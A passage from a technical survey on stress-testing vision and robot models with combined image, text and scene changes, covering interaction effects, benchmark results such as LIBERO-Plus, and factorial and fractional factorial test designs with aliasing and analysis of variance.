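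The assumption fails partly because the stronger version of a change in this study does not always include the weaker version. Typing errors can fall on different letters at different strengths, and brightness can go up at one strength and down at the next. The 25 severe tests missed some of the affected Qwen2.5-VL questions, and more than half of those failed a test with the image change at full strength and the text change one step below.

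Wan and Wang also compared methods for choosing the joint tests, with a limit of 25 tests per question. The figures are the share of affected questions that each method found.

| Method | BLIP-2 | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.7% | 40.3% | 43.2% | 43.7% |
| Covering arrays, average of 64 | 51.3% | 55.4% | 52.7% | 57.1% |
| Strongest changes first | 60.7% | 67.5% | 65.2% | 67.7% |
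| Combinations that other models failed most often | 65.9% | 78.6% | 80.0% | 80.2% |

The covering arrays included every pair of levels from four factors: the kind and strength of the image change, and the kind and strength of the text change. They did better than random choice, but testing the strongest changes first revealed more affected questions than even the best of the 64 arrays. Many failures depended on a particular combination of all four factors, which an array that covers only pairs may not include.

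Learning from other models worked best, although the improvement for BLIP-2 was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The method requires few queries only if a laboratory already has the earlier results, because collecting them would take between 327,000 and 420,000 queries to the other three models. It also favours combinations that have caused problems before, so it may be less useful for a new model with an unusual weakness.

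### Camera, lighting and background

*LIBERO-Plus* is closer to the teapot test because it combines changes of camera, lighting and background in rendered scenes. It tested OpenVLA-OFT on robot tasks under six single changes and all 15 pairs of them, with 2,000 trials each. For every pair, the success rate was 1.7 to 11.4 points lower than the product of the success rates for the two changes alone. The gap was smallest for lighting with a new object layout and largest for camera with background.

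*LIBERO-Plus* interprets these shortfalls as interaction. It reports statistically significant departures from the multiplicative rule in 12 of the 15 pairs, and the other three all involved lighting. But if the two changes in a pair tend to break different cases, the joint success rate can fall below the product of the individual rates even if no case fails only when the changes are combined.

A stricter test compares the joint failure rate with the sum of the two single failure rates. If combining the changes creates no new failures, the joint rate cannot exceed that sum. Any excess must therefore come from cases that fail only when the changes are combined. Without new failures, the joint rate can equal the sum only if no case fails under both changes applied separately.

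| Pair of changes | Failure rates alone | Joint failure rate predicted by multiplying success rates | Sum of the single failure rates | Measured joint failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and background | 42.7%, 14.3% | 50.9% | 57.0% | 62.3% |
| Image noise and background | 28.5%, 14.3% | 38.7% | 42.8% | 49.0% |
| Camera and lighting | 42.7%, 17.9% | 53.0% | 60.6% | 60.4% |
| Lighting and background | 17.9%, 14.3% | 29.6% | 32.2% | 32.9% |

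The first two pairs exceed the sum by 5 and 6 points, which is more than sampling error can plausibly explain with 2,000 trials. At least that share of trials must have been emergent failures. Lighting with background and layout with background each exceed the sum by less than a point, which could be noise. The remaining 11 pairs stay below the sum, so their success rates alone don't prove that any emergent failures occurred. Some probably did, because Sawada and Kasahara found that this model's single-change failures tend to occur in the same cases, and that overlap should raise joint success above the product.

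With the camera in its usual place, a new background lowered success from 97.1% to 85.8%, a loss of 11 points. With the camera moved, the same kind of change lowered success from 57.3% to 37.7%, a loss of almost 20 points. A sweep that changed one factor at a time would miss the larger loss, and a tester who changed only the background would reasonably conclude that the background mattered little.

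These figures show that camera and background changes interact in the one model they describe. They can't show which scenes fail only when both change, because *LIBERO-Plus* reports success rates without linking each scene's results across conditions.

### A collapse that needs another explanation

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), another benchmark built on LIBERO, reports much larger effects. It defines 42 kinds of change, with 22 present from the start of a task and 20 occurring while the robot is working. Five models attempted eight tasks under selected combinations. The benchmark compares the success rate under each combination with the lowest success rate under any one of its changes alone. The paper notes that a lower rate under the combination does not by itself show an interaction, since separate failures could have accumulated.

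Adding up the failures under each change alone cannot explain the largest drops. One combination pairs the changes that the benchmark labels S09 and S13. OpenVLA-OFT failed 30.4% of attempts under S09 alone and 5.8% under S13 alone. If combining them caused no new failures, it would fail at most 36.2% of attempts, but it failed 87.5%. The other four models did about as badly, as did all five models on two more combinations that included S09. Across the three combinations, success rates ranged from 9.2% to 12.9%, although every model succeeded in at least 69% of attempts under each change alone.

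Such similar results from five different models are suspicious. A model that always succeeded at one of the eight tasks and always failed the other seven would score 12.5%. The combination may therefore have made most of the tasks impossible or introduced an error into them, in which case the scores don't measure the models' abilities. A breakdown by task would show whether this happened, as would checking whether a person can complete the combined tasks by controlling the robot.

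Two other results for π0.5 are harder to dismiss in this way. The model succeeded in 94.2% of attempts when the instruction was reworded partway through the task, and in 65.3% when the robot had to recover from a disturbance. With both changes, it succeeded in 17.5%. If combining them caused no new failures, the success rate would be at least 59.5%, which is 100% minus the two single failure rates. When the same disturbance was combined with a change in the object's target position, the model succeeded in 22.9% of attempts, compared with at least 42.2% by the same calculation. Either result could still reflect a fault in how the simulator combines the two events, but neither score is close to what the model would get by solving some tasks every time and failing the rest every time.

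### Predictable averages, unpredictable cases

There is also evidence that the effects of combined changes are fairly predictable. *TestifAI* (2026) uses accuracy under one and two changes to predict accuracy under three and four, with an aggregate error below 7%. This is encouraging for testers who can't test every combination. But the predictions rely on tests that already include pairs, so they don't justify testing only one change at a time.

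However, single changes are enough to predict some averages. Wan and Wang's results allow a check of this over all 1,500 questions. The predicted accuracy is a model's accuracy on the original questions minus its average loss from changing the image and its average loss from changing the text. This can be compared with the model's measured average accuracy over the 400 combinations.

| Model | Original questions | One change | Two changes, predicted | Two changes, measured |
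|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 41.33% | 40.00% | 38.67% | 38.58% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 69.13% | 67.90% | 66.67% | 66.63% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 71.47% | 69.38% | 67.29% | 67.28% |
| Qwen3-VL | 75.60% | 74.28% | 72.96% | 72.96% |

The predictions are correct to within a tenth of a point. But in the same models, at least a fifth of the questions that passed every single-factor test failed at least one combination of changes.

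Both can be true because errors in opposite directions cancel. An emergent failure makes the prediction too high, because neither change alone caused a loss. A compensated success makes it too low. So does a question that fails under the image change alone and also under the text change alone, because the prediction subtracts two losses for a question that can fail only once. Over 600,000 joint tests per model, these errors almost exactly balance.

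Wan and Wang use a small example to show that average accuracy can miss failures that appear only when changes are combined. A model answers four questions correctly in their original form. With one change at a time, it still answers the first question correctly under either change, the second only with the altered image, the third only with the altered text, and the fourth under neither. In one possible joint test, with both changes applied, it answers the first and third questions correctly. In another, it answers the second and third correctly. Accuracy is 50% both times, but only the second result contains an emergent failure, because the model misses the first question, the only one it had answered correctly under each change alone.

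The close match in the table is also partly due to how mild the changes were. Each lowered accuracy by only one or two points on average, which leaves little room for a large error in the prediction. The changes in *LIBERO-Plus* were much more damaging, and the average was less predictable. For camera and background together, subtracting the two separate losses from 97.1% predicts a success rate of about 46%, but the measured rate was 37.7%.

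Averaging over many combinations can also hide particular weaknesses. In cases where Qwen2.5-VL had passed the original question and both single tests, it failed 4.0% of the time when blur was combined with neighbouring-key errors. This was the highest rate for any pairing of an image change with a text change. A problem of this size matters little when estimating overall accuracy, but it matters to a tester looking for a hidden shortcut. A prediction error of several percent is small for an average but would be larger than this entire effect.

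## Choosing the factors, levels and pass criterion

Each of these experiments could find joint failures only among the changes its designers included. Testers choose most of these changes before picking a design, and a poor choice limits what even a test of every combination can find.

### Listing the factors

The task is the obvious first source of factors. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) used CV-HAZOP, a checklist of computer vision hazards that covers light sources, the medium the light crosses, the object, the observer and the algorithm. They kept the 954 of its 1,470 entries that a change to a single image can represent. A checklist like this stops a tester from forgetting the lens or the air, but it is unlikely to include the quirks of one training set, such as coffee appearing in mugs.

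The coffee factor in 3DB came from an earlier failure. Leclerc and colleagues coloured each part of the mug's surface according to the model's accuracy when that part was visible, and found a problem with the interior. One person went from the idea that coffee mattered to a measured result in less than a day. If training images are labelled for background or time of day, a tester can also count how often each value occurs with each class and treat any strong imbalance as a candidate factor.

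Coverage can stop tracking error when an important factor is left out, as Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) show in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*. They described handwritten digits by four factors: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, how much ink it has, and which of 25 regions it falls into when a neural network compresses the image. They then rotated the digits and calculated the share of the upright digits' value pairs that no longer appeared. As the rotation increased from 0 to 90 degrees, this share rose from 0 to 28%, and the accuracy of a classifier trained on upright digits fell from 99% to 17%. Without the region factor, the correlation between coverage and error disappeared, because rotation barely affects loops and ink. A test can therefore cover every pair of the listed factors and still miss the change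 that makes the model fail.

If a tester in the teapot test leaves out the background as a factor and always uses the grey wall, the classifier with redundant cues will pass all 256 remaining configurations. If the background instead varies at random and nobody records it, the classifier that fails on backlit forest scenes will fail a quarter of backlit images for no apparent reason. Results that vary at supposedly identical settings are a good sign that a factor is missing.

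Merging two factors saves renders but loses combinations. Suppose the tester merges light and background into one "environment" factor, with the wall lit from above, the kitchen from the left, the street from the right and the forest from behind. These four environments cover only 4 of the 16 pairs of light and background. The test happens to find the backlit forest failure, but can't show whether the light or the forest caused it. If the forest were lit from the left instead, the test would miss the failure.

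Sawada and Kasahara's camera change combines five quantities, and they fixed its total size, so a larger change in one quantity leaves less room for change in the others. At the severe level, the camera can move 27.9 degrees around the table if nothing else changes, but only about 12.5 degrees if the change is spread evenly over all five quantities. Therefore, no test at that level combines the largest values of all five.

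### Choosing the levels

Combinatorial tests need a finite list of values, so the tester has to choose specific values for a continuous factor. Suppose a model fails over a 30-degree range of camera angles that could lie anywhere on the circle. Four equally spaced angles have a one in three chance of hitting that range, and it takes twelve to be certain. One image at 90 degrees does not test the angles around it, even if that level is called a "bin".

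The rotated digits show how much the choice of levels matters. As rotation increased from 0 to 90 degrees in steps of 15, accuracy was 99%, 95%, 75%, 44%, 27%, 20% and 17%. The classifier would look robust if tested only at 0 and 15 degrees. Testing only at 0 and 90 would reveal the drop, but a straight line between those results predicts 58% at 45 degrees, which is 14 percentage points too high.

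A tester can check between levels by rendering the midpoints for a sample of objects and adding a level wherever a midpoint fails but the levels on both sides pass. The tester can also draw a random value near the chosen level for each object, so that the repeats gradually fill the gaps. The tester then has to use the same value in that object's single and combined tests, or the images will no longer be matched.

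Passing the strongest level doesn't guarantee passing the milder ones, as the blurred photographs and mistyped questions showed. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for models that count people in crowds, found that average error rose with severity for all 23 kinds of image damage, but cautions that this need not hold for every image or model.

Distortions set to the same level number can also differ in difficulty. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) notes that severity scales from different research communities rarely match. In *CrowdCC*, the average relative worsening under one kind of blur rose from 17.71% at the lightest level to 181.89% at the strongest, while the figure for several other kinds of damage changed much less. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by tuning each of six distortions so that performance ran from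 nearly perfect to chance. The middle levels are then the most useful for combined tests, because a second change has room to make the result better or worse. But levels tuned on one model may be too easy or too hard for another.

A named level such as "kitchen" also stands for only one of many possible scenes. Leclerc and colleagues rendered the mug in 408 environments and found that accuracy tended to be highest against skies, fields and mountains, and lowest against indoor scenes, cities and buildings. Clutter seems to explain this, since accuracy was lower on backgrounds with more edges. A tester with a single cluttered kitchen can't tell a problem with kitchens from a problem with clutter, so a tidy one is worth including too.

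### Combinations that cannot occur

Some combinations make no physical sense, and the tester should remove them before counting anything. Cody and colleagues define coverage as the share of *valid* combinations that a set of tests includes.

Suppose the kitchen is too small for the camera to stand 4 m away, and the teapot can be upside down only on the kitchen's drying rack. The first rule removes 64 of the 1,024 configurations and the second removes 192, which leaves 768. The rules directly exclude four pairs of levels. Together they also exclude a fifth, an upside-down pot at 4 m, because an upside-down pot has to be in the kitchen. If the tester still counts this pair among those to cover, the test can't reach full coverage however many images it includes.

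These rules would also stop the single-factor sweep from testing the upside-down pot at all, because the baseline has the grey wall.

A rule should exclude only impossible combinations. Zebra-striped teapots are rare, for example, but they are a good test of reliance on texture. Testers also shouldn't assume that two problems rarely coincide. *DRIVE-C* (2026), a set of driving videos with one kind of damage per clip, acknowledges that different kinds of damage often occur together in real driving, such as rain with an obstructed lens or low light with motion blur.

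### When combined changes destroy the answer

The main objection to combined tests is that several harsh changes can remove the information a model needs. A scene containing a teapot may be rendered as a black rectangle, yet the correct answer on record is still "teapot". Even a single change can do this. In *BYO-Eval* (Arnould, Khazem and Ali Mehenni, 2025), two models overcounted objects as the blur increased. Arnould and colleagues suggest that blur merges pixels into what look like extra objects, in which case the right count may no longer be recoverable.

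Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an input valid if a human expert can confidently give it a label from the task. A valid input need not be realistic, so a zebra-striped teapot is valid as long as people can see that it is a teapot. In their study of five image generators, automated checks accepted 84% of the images and agreed with people 78% of the time. The checks measure how closely an image resembles the training data, so they may reject the unfamiliar combinations that a stress test needs. They also don't test whether the label is still right. For this reason, *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) had two people label each image with a class or as "invalid".

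Limiting severity is an easier remedy. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out the strongest of five levels of image damage because it often hides the object. Hu and colleagues set their limits using data from about 2,000 people, who saw each image for a fifth of a second and decided whether it contained a car. On a scale of visual change from 0 to 1, human accuracy held until the change reached 0.48 for colour jitter and 0.98 for blur.

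But they measured one kind of change at a time. An image with both the maximum tolerable frost and the maximum tolerable blur may well be unrecognisable, and there is no obvious way to combine limits as different as 0.48 and 0.98 into a limit for a mixture. Separate limits are useful for removing levels that are too severe on their own, but people still need to look at the combined images. They should see a sample of the model's passes as well as its failures, because removing unrecognisable images only from the failures makes the failure rate too low.

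The result also depends on how long people look. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024), people recognised 98.9% of unusually posed objects with unlimited time, 88.4% with 150 milliseconds and 69.8% with 40 milliseconds. A short viewing time may be fair when comparing people with a system that has to react quickly, but the tester should let people take their time when checking whether the image still contains enough information to answer.

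Even then, a person's failure doesn't prove that the information is gone. Li and colleagues collected 11,400 answers from 19 people on their distorted images, and the best models matched or beat the best people. A correct answer from any reliable observer, human or machine, is evidence that the image is still usable. This partly answers the objection to the robot experiment. Sawada and Kasahara report no human check of the combined conditions, but VLA-JEPA completed 87% of the mild joint tests, so at least that many were possible. Human checks are most useful for the cases that every model failed.

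### Checking the generator

The renderer also has to change only what the tester specifies. Sarkar's faulty generator showed how a leak, or unintended change, can cause one factor's effect to be attributed to another. A leak can also create an interaction that has nothing to do with the model.

Many renderers leave out anything closer to the camera than a set distance. Suppose this distance is 0.4 m and the teapot's spout is 15 cm long. The renderer shows the whole pot when it is side-on at either 0.5 m or 1 m, and when the spout points towards a camera 1 m away. When the spout points towards a camera at 0.5 m, the renderer cuts off its tip. If the classifier scores 5 on the three images of the whole pot and 1 on the image without the tip, the interaction contrast is 1 − 5 − 5 + 5 = −4, the same as for the backlit forest. The tester would report that the classifier can't handle close views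 with the spout pointing towards the camera, although the renderer never produced such a view properly.

3DB can output a map of which pixels belong to each object and a map of each pixel's depth, which makes some leaks easy to find. Changing the background, light or texture should leave both maps of the teapot unchanged. To check the spout, the tester can compare the depth map with the pot's known shape. These checks should also cover combined changes, because settings that work properly alone, as they do here, can still fail together.

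A comparison with photographs can reveal other faults, but how well it does so depends on the measure. Arnould and colleagues recreated 80 rendered chess scenes with real pieces and found correlations above 0.99 between the average counts on renders and photographs for six of eight models. These correlations are only limited evidence that a model behaves the same way on both. The scenes had from one to eight pieces, so any model whose average count rises steadily with the number of pieces will produce a high correlation, even if it fails on different scenes in the two sets.

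### Choosing what to record

The simplest outcome is whether the answer is right. The *loss* is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the right answer, so it rises as that probability falls. The *margin* is the logarithm of that probability minus the logarithm of the highest probability for any wrong answer, and is positive when the model passes. A *flip* is any change of answer between two matched images. The table shows these outcomes for three hypothetical changes in lighting.

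| Answer before → after | Probability of "teapot" | Highest wrong probability | Pass/fail | Loss | Margin | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| teapot → teapot | 0.90 → 0.60 | 0.05 → 0.30 | pass → pass | 0.11 → 0.51 | 2.89 → 0.69 | no |
| teapot → vase | 0.55 → 0.40 | 0.30 → 0.50 | pass → fail | 0.60 → 0.92 | 0.61 → −0.22 | yes |
| vase → bucket | 0.20 → 0.20 | 0.60 → 0.60 | fail → fail | 1.61 → 1.61 | −1.10 → −1.10 | yes |

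Only the loss and margin show the weakening in the first row, and only the flip shows that the light affected the answer in the last row. Margins are usually best for finding cue reliance, as with the redundant cues. Flips can be counted without scores or labels. Hu and colleagues give an example in which ResNet-50 classified one in three images correctly both before and after changes in brightness. Accuracy hadn't fallen, but one of the six altered images had received a different answer.

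When the answer is a number, the size and direction of the error can point to a cause that accuracy alone would not suggest. LLaMA-4-Scout located a chess piece correctly on a 4 × 4 board only 29% of the time. It often gave positions outside the board, and Arnould and colleagues think it probably answered as if the board were the usual 8 × 8.

The tester should set the pass mark before seeing the results and keep a record of each run. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) changes a robot's surroundings during a task and compares each run with one that has the same starting state, random seed and earlier actions but no change. The tester can then identify which successes became failures.

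### Repeats

A result from one teapot may be due to a feature of that teapot, such as its handle. Repeating the test with other teapots shows whether the problem is general, and repeating it with new random seeds shows how much of the result is due to chance. If a classifier always gives the same answer to the same image, running that image again adds no information, so the repeats need different objects or slightly different scenes. Models that answer partly at random also need repeats on the same scene, and Cody and colleagues warn that testing each combination once may not be enough for such models.

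Estimating an interaction takes more repeats than estimating a single accuracy to the same precision. Arnould and colleagues used between 5 and 40 images per level. If the true accuracy is 50%, the standard error from n independent images is 0.5/√n, or 16 percentage points for 10 images. The interaction contrast combines four such accuracies, so its standard error is 1/√n, which is 32 points with 10 images per condition, 16 with 40 and 5 with 400. Using the same objects in all four conditions usually reduces this error.

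Results from images of the same object tend to be similar, so they give less information than results from the same number of images of different objects. Sawada and Kasahara allowed for this by resampling whole tasks, each with its ten cases, when they calculated their intervals. If results within a task had a correlation of 0.2, their 400 cases would estimate a success rate about as precisely as 143 independent ones. With a fixed number of renders, a tester who wants to know about teapots in general should therefore add more teapots before adding more views of the same teapot.

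## Factorial and fractional factorial designs

After fixing the factors, levels and outcome, the tester chooses which configurations to render. A *full factorial design* includes all of them. For the teapot, this requires 1,024 images with four levels per factor, or 2^5 = 32 with two. The two-level design below keeps the baseline level of each factor, coded −1, and one alternative, coded +1.

| Letter | Factor | −1 | +1 |
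|---|---|---|---|
| A | Light direction | above | behind the teapot |
| B | Background | grey wall | forest |
| C | Camera distance | 1 m | 2 m |
| D | Surface texture | white glaze | zebra stripes |
| E | Object pose | side view | spout towards camera |

The smaller test gives no information about kitchens or steel teapots, and testing only two distances can't show whether the score dips between 1 m and 2 m.

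### How each render informs every effect

Each factor is at +1 in 16 of the 32 images and at −1 in the other 16. Its main effect is the average outcome at +1 minus the average outcome at −1. All five main effects come from the same 32 images, split in five different ways.

A two-level sweep of five factors takes six renders and compares one image with one other for each factor. Comparing 16 images with 16 others would take 16 baseline images and 16 more for each factor, or 96 in total. In *Trimming the FAT out of Experimental Methods*, Anderson does the same calculation for three factors, where 8 factorial runs match 16 one-at-a-time runs.

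Statisticians like this mainly because averaging reduces noise. If a single result has variance σ², an effect estimated from N runs has variance 4σ²/N (Box and Hunter, 1961, *The 2k-p Fractional Factorial Designs Part I*). With 32 runs that is σ²/8, compared with 2σ² for the difference between two single runs. A classifier that always gives the same output for the same image has no such noise, but the design still helps because its 16 comparisons cover every combination of settings of the other four factors, while the sweep's one comparison covers only the baseline.

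The tester can also estimate interactions from the same images. To estimate the one between light and background, the tester multiplies the codes for A and B in each image, then subtracts the average outcome where the product is −1 from the average where it is +1. By convention, the result is half the interaction contrast, averaged over the other three factors. The tester can estimate 31 effects from the 32 images: 5 main effects, 10 two-factor interactions, 10 three-factor interactions, 5 four-factor interactions and 1 five-factor interaction.

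### Conjunctions and reversals in a balanced design

Let f be 1 when the classifier fails and 0 when it passes. A failure that needs two factors at +1 together, like the backlit forest, can be written as

f = (1 + x₁)(1 + x₂)/4 = 1/4 + x₁/4 + x₂/4 + x₁x₂/4

where x₁ and x₂ are the two codes. The expansion gives the two main effects and the interaction equal weight. Moving x₁ from −1 to +1 raises the average failure rate from 0 to 50%, and so does moving x₂. A tester who looked only at the main effects would therefore still see that something was wrong with both the light and the background. The sweep from (−1, −1) gets f = 0 all three times.

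In the reversal example, however, the brightness-contrast classifier scored 5 when the pot stood out from its background and 2 when it didn't, so its formula contains only a constant and the product x₁x₂. The main effects are therefore zero even in the full factorial, and a tester who reports only main effects will miss a problem that the sweep would at least have recorded.

### Cutting 32 renders to 16 or 8

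In a *fractional factorial design*, the tester renders only a chosen part of the full set. To halve the teapot test, the tester writes out all 16 combinations of A, B, C and D, then sets E in each image to the product of the other four codes. To cut the test to eight images, the tester writes out all combinations of A, B and C, then sets D = AB and E = AC.

With fewer images, we can't separate as many effects. If D always equals AB, the same split of the images measures both the effect of texture and the interaction of light with background. The two effects are *aliases*, and the calculation gives only their sum. In *Finding The Active Factors in Fractionated Screening Experiments*, Box uses "alias" for the whole combination of effects that one such comparison estimates.

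A little algebra gives the full list of aliases. A code multiplied by itself is +1, written I, so multiplying both sides of D = AB by D gives ABD = I. Statisticians call ABD a *word*. The other rule gives the word ACE, and the product of the two words is BCDE, since the A's cancel. Multiplying each word by A gives BD, CE and ABCDE, which are the aliases of the main effect of light.

The *resolution* of a design is the length of its shortest word, written as a Roman numeral. The 16-image design has the single word ABCDE, so its resolution is V. The 8-image design has resolution III.

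| Resolution | Main effects are mixed with | Pair interactions are mixed with |
|---|---|---|
| III | pair interactions | main effects, and often other pairs |
| IV | interactions of three or more factors | other pair interactions |
| V | interactions of four or more factors | interactions of three or more factors |

The possible reduction in renders grows with the number of factors. MAPS has nine, so a full two-level design takes 512 renders per object. According to *Tables of 2k-p Fractional Factorial Designs*, a textbook appendix, 128 renders are enough to avoid confounding any of the nine main effects and 36 pairwise interactions with one another. At 100 images a second, rendering all 2,618 objects this way would take under an hour. With 32 renders, the main effects are still not confounded with pairwise interactions, but many of the pairwise interactions are confounded with each other.

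### A worked example of aliasing

Suppose the classifier fails only on backlit teapots in the forest, where it scores 1 instead of 5. The eight images give these scores:

| A: light | B: background | C: distance | D = AB: texture | E = AC: pose | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | 5 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 5 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 5 |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 1 |
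| −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 5 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | 5 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 5 |
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 1 |

The design finds the failure, which the sweep missed. But the four striped teapots average 3 and the four white ones average 5, so texture appears to have a main effect of −2. The estimates for light and background are also −2, and those for distance and pose are zero. A tester who assumes there are no interactions will report three separate weaknesses, one of which doesn't exist, and a developer may then retrain the model on striped teapots.

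The formula 4 − A − B − D reproduces all eight scores exactly, so nothing in them shows that it fails for other combinations. For a white teapot lit from behind in the forest, it predicts a score of 3, a pass, but the real score is 1.

The design is even more misleading for the brightness-contrast classifier. Suppose the two textures are white glaze and dark wood, and the two backgrounds are the grey wall and the bright kitchen. In this design BD = A, so all four backlit teapots score 5 and all four lit from above score 2. The tester would conclude that the classifier needs a backlight, although lighting has no effect on it.

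In the 16-image design, the backlit forest gives effects of −2 for light, −2 for background, −2 for their interaction and zero for everything else, the pattern expected of a conjunction. The interaction of light and background is still aliased with CDE, the three-way interaction of distance, texture and pose, so the tester has to assume that CDE is zero.

Box and Hunter describe a real case at a new manufacturing plant where filtration took too long. Engineers tested seven possible causes in eight runs. Three estimates stood out: −10.9 minutes for changing the water supply, −16.6 for raising the temperature and −22.8 for adding caustic soda more slowly. The engineers then repeated the design with every sign reversed, which separates main effects from pair interactions. The estimate for temperature alone shrank to −0.4. The remaining −16.2 minutes belonged to a group of three interactions,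 and Box and Hunter judged the one between water and caustic soda by far the most likely cause.

Filtration averaged 68.5 minutes with the usual water and fast addition. Slower addition alone reduced the average to 65.4 minutes, and well water alone raised it to 78.0, so an engineer testing one change at a time would probably have rejected the well water. Both changes together reduced the average to 42.6 minutes. Further runs with only those two changes took about 40 minutes, and the plant adopted both.

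Follow-up runs are much easier with a renderer than in a factory. For the backlit forest, one more image of the same scene with a white teapot would settle whether the stripes are necessary. An eight-run design can therefore be a reasonable start if the tester treats its main effects as provisional and checks them. Stat-Ease's *Randomized Factorial Designs*, a guide to choosing designs in software, marks resolution III in red and advises the reader to stop and think.

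### When leaving runs out is reasonable

Reduced designs rely on two regularities. *Effect sparsity* means only a few of the possible effects are large. *Effect hierarchy* means main effects tend to be larger than pair interactions, which tend to be larger than interactions among three or more factors. If both hold, a tester who attributes each estimate to the simplest effect in its alias list will usually be right.

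Box and Hunter expect this when the outcome varies smoothly with a continuous factor, or when the two versions of a qualitative factor behave similarly in some respects. They call it a supposition that should be checked.

The evidence from engineering is mixed. Frey, Engelhardt and Greitzer (2003), in *A role for "one-factor-at-a-time" experimentation in parameter design*, collected 66 outcomes from 27 published full factorial experiments and calculated how much of the variation caused by the factors came from interactions. The share was below a quarter for 35 outcomes and above half for 21. Frey and colleagues acknowledge that their method may overstate interactions, because it counts noise as interaction in experiments without repeats. Even so, hierarchy looks more like a tendency than a law. Whether it holds depends on what the experimenter measures. In one experiment on light bulbs, interactions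 accounted for 3% of the variation in one measure of bulb life and 87% in another.

Stress tests give a particular reason to doubt hierarchy. A failure that needs k factors at particular levels is a product of k terms like the ones above, and expanding it gives 2^k − 1 effects of equal size, so the highest-order interaction is as large as any main effect. A tester who assumes that high-order interactions are negligible therefore excludes the combinations they are trying to find.

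The assumption is safer for averages over many objects and for raw scores. Wan and Wang found that averages can be almost perfectly additive even when individual cases are not, so a fractional design may describe a model's average behaviour well but mispredict its behaviour on an individual teapot.

### SDRS, a factorial audit of vision models

Sarkar proposes factorial designs as a routine check on vision models and calls the method Synthetic Designed Experiments for Representational Sufficiency (SDRS). The tester renders a planned set of images, records the model's loss on each, and uses *analysis of variance* to find which factors the loss depends on.

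Analysis of variance divides the variation in an outcome into parts. For one factor, it groups the images by level and compares the variation between the group averages with the variation within the groups. F is the ratio of the first to the second, after each is divided by its number of independent comparisons. If the factor makes no difference, F is around 1.

Sarkar's main test used the simple shapes in which horizontal position revealed the class during training. The training images also showed only 5 of the 40 possible orientations. The table gives F for each factor before and after further training to correct these two faults. The share of variation is calculated from F as F(L − 1) / [F(L − 1) + n − L], where L is the number of levels and n is the number of images.

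| Factor | Levels | F before | Share of variation in loss before | F after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 3 | 219.7 | 8.1% | 8.3 |
| Orientation | 40 | 45.9 | 26.5% | 20.3 |
| Size | 6 | 5.8 | 0.6% | 26.3 |
| Horizontal position | 32 | 2.1 | 1.3% | 1.0 |
| Vertical position | 32 | 1.5 | 0.9% | 1.5 |

The audit clearly identifies the orientation gap. Horizontal position is also statistically significant, but its F statistic is lower than that of size, which had no planted fault. F is a poor way to rank factors with different numbers of levels, and position explains more of the variation than size does. But it explains only 1.3%, which is very little for a cue that matched the class perfectly in training.

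The likely explanation is that the effect of position reverses from one shape to another. A classifier that relied entirely on position would label everything on the left a square, everything in the middle an ellipse and everything on the right a heart. In each third of the image it would be right about one shape and wrong about the other two, so its average loss would be the same everywhere. The shortcut shows up in the interaction between shape and position, which Sarkar's one-way analysis doesn't test because it takes each factor separately. He acknowledges that settings with many interactions may need a multi-way analysis.

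The same figures suggest that the main effects account for roughly 37% of the variation in the loss, which leaves roughly 63% for interactions. None of the variation is noise, because the five factors completely determine each image and a trained network gives the same output for the same image. This would put the model among the most interaction-heavy third of the engineering outcomes that Frey and colleagues collected, so it is a poor candidate for a design that relies on hierarchy. Other models may well behave differently, since this is one small network with a deliberately planted shortcut.

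Sarkar also wrongly states that eight runs can test five factors at resolution IV, with unconfounded main effects, using D = AB and E = AC. These are the rules of the eight-image teapot test, and *Tables of 2k-p Fractional Factorial Designs* lists that design as resolution III, with no clear effects. The main effects are not aliased with one another, but each is aliased with a two-factor interaction. No other rules would give resolution IV in eight runs, because every word in the defining relation would need at least four letters. Any two such words chosen from A to E share at least three letters, so their product, which is also in the defining relation, has at most two. Either one factor would never change or two would always change together.

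The error doesn't affect the reported results, because the experiments didn't use the eight-run design. Sarkar ran the audits on balanced samples of 5,000 images of shapes and 400 images of more complex scenes. The results show what an audit can find with a large balanced sample, but the eight-run design remains untested. It would have been hard to use on the shapes, because with two levels per factor the tester would have had to leave out one of the three shapes or merge two.

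The audit is useful for explaining the failure, but its diagnosis did not lead to the best repair. Extra training on images aimed at the two faults raised accuracy from 49.9% to 79.0%, while training on the same number of images drawn at random from the full range raised it to 82.4%.

### Reading a change in F

The 400-image audit tested a network that labels every pixel of a scene. Its training scenes had varied only in the objects' material, and its loss in the audit depended heavily on background clutter (F = 89.8). Sarkar then trained it further with extra scenes and a penalty for responding to the background or the light's direction. F for background clutter fell to 9.8, but F for camera angle rose from 2.2 to 134.5 and F for light intensity from 10.3 to 97.6. Sarkar calls this *sensitivity transfer* and suggests that the network began relying less on the penalized cues and more on others.

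That may be right, but F can rise even when a factor causes no more error than before. Overlap between the predicted and true regions went from 0.948 to 0.998, so very little error remained. By the same formula, camera angle accounted for about 1% of the variation in loss before the correction and 40% after it, but the 40% is probably a share of a much smaller total. Comparing the average loss at each camera angle before and after the correction would show whether the network had become worse at any of them.

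In the audit of the faulty image generator, the style setting also changed the object's size. Compared with the clean generator, F for style rose from 2.4 to 7.1 and F for size fell from 11.4 to 3.6. Sarkar takes this as evidence that the audit can detect leaks between factors, but the change is visible only by comparison with results from a clean generator, which a tester usually doesn't have. F for shape also fell, from 8.7 to 4.6, although the leak didn't involve shape. Such a leak works like an alias inside the renderer, and no choice of configurations can remove it. Measuring the size of the rendered objects would be a more direct check.

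### The case for changing one factor at a time

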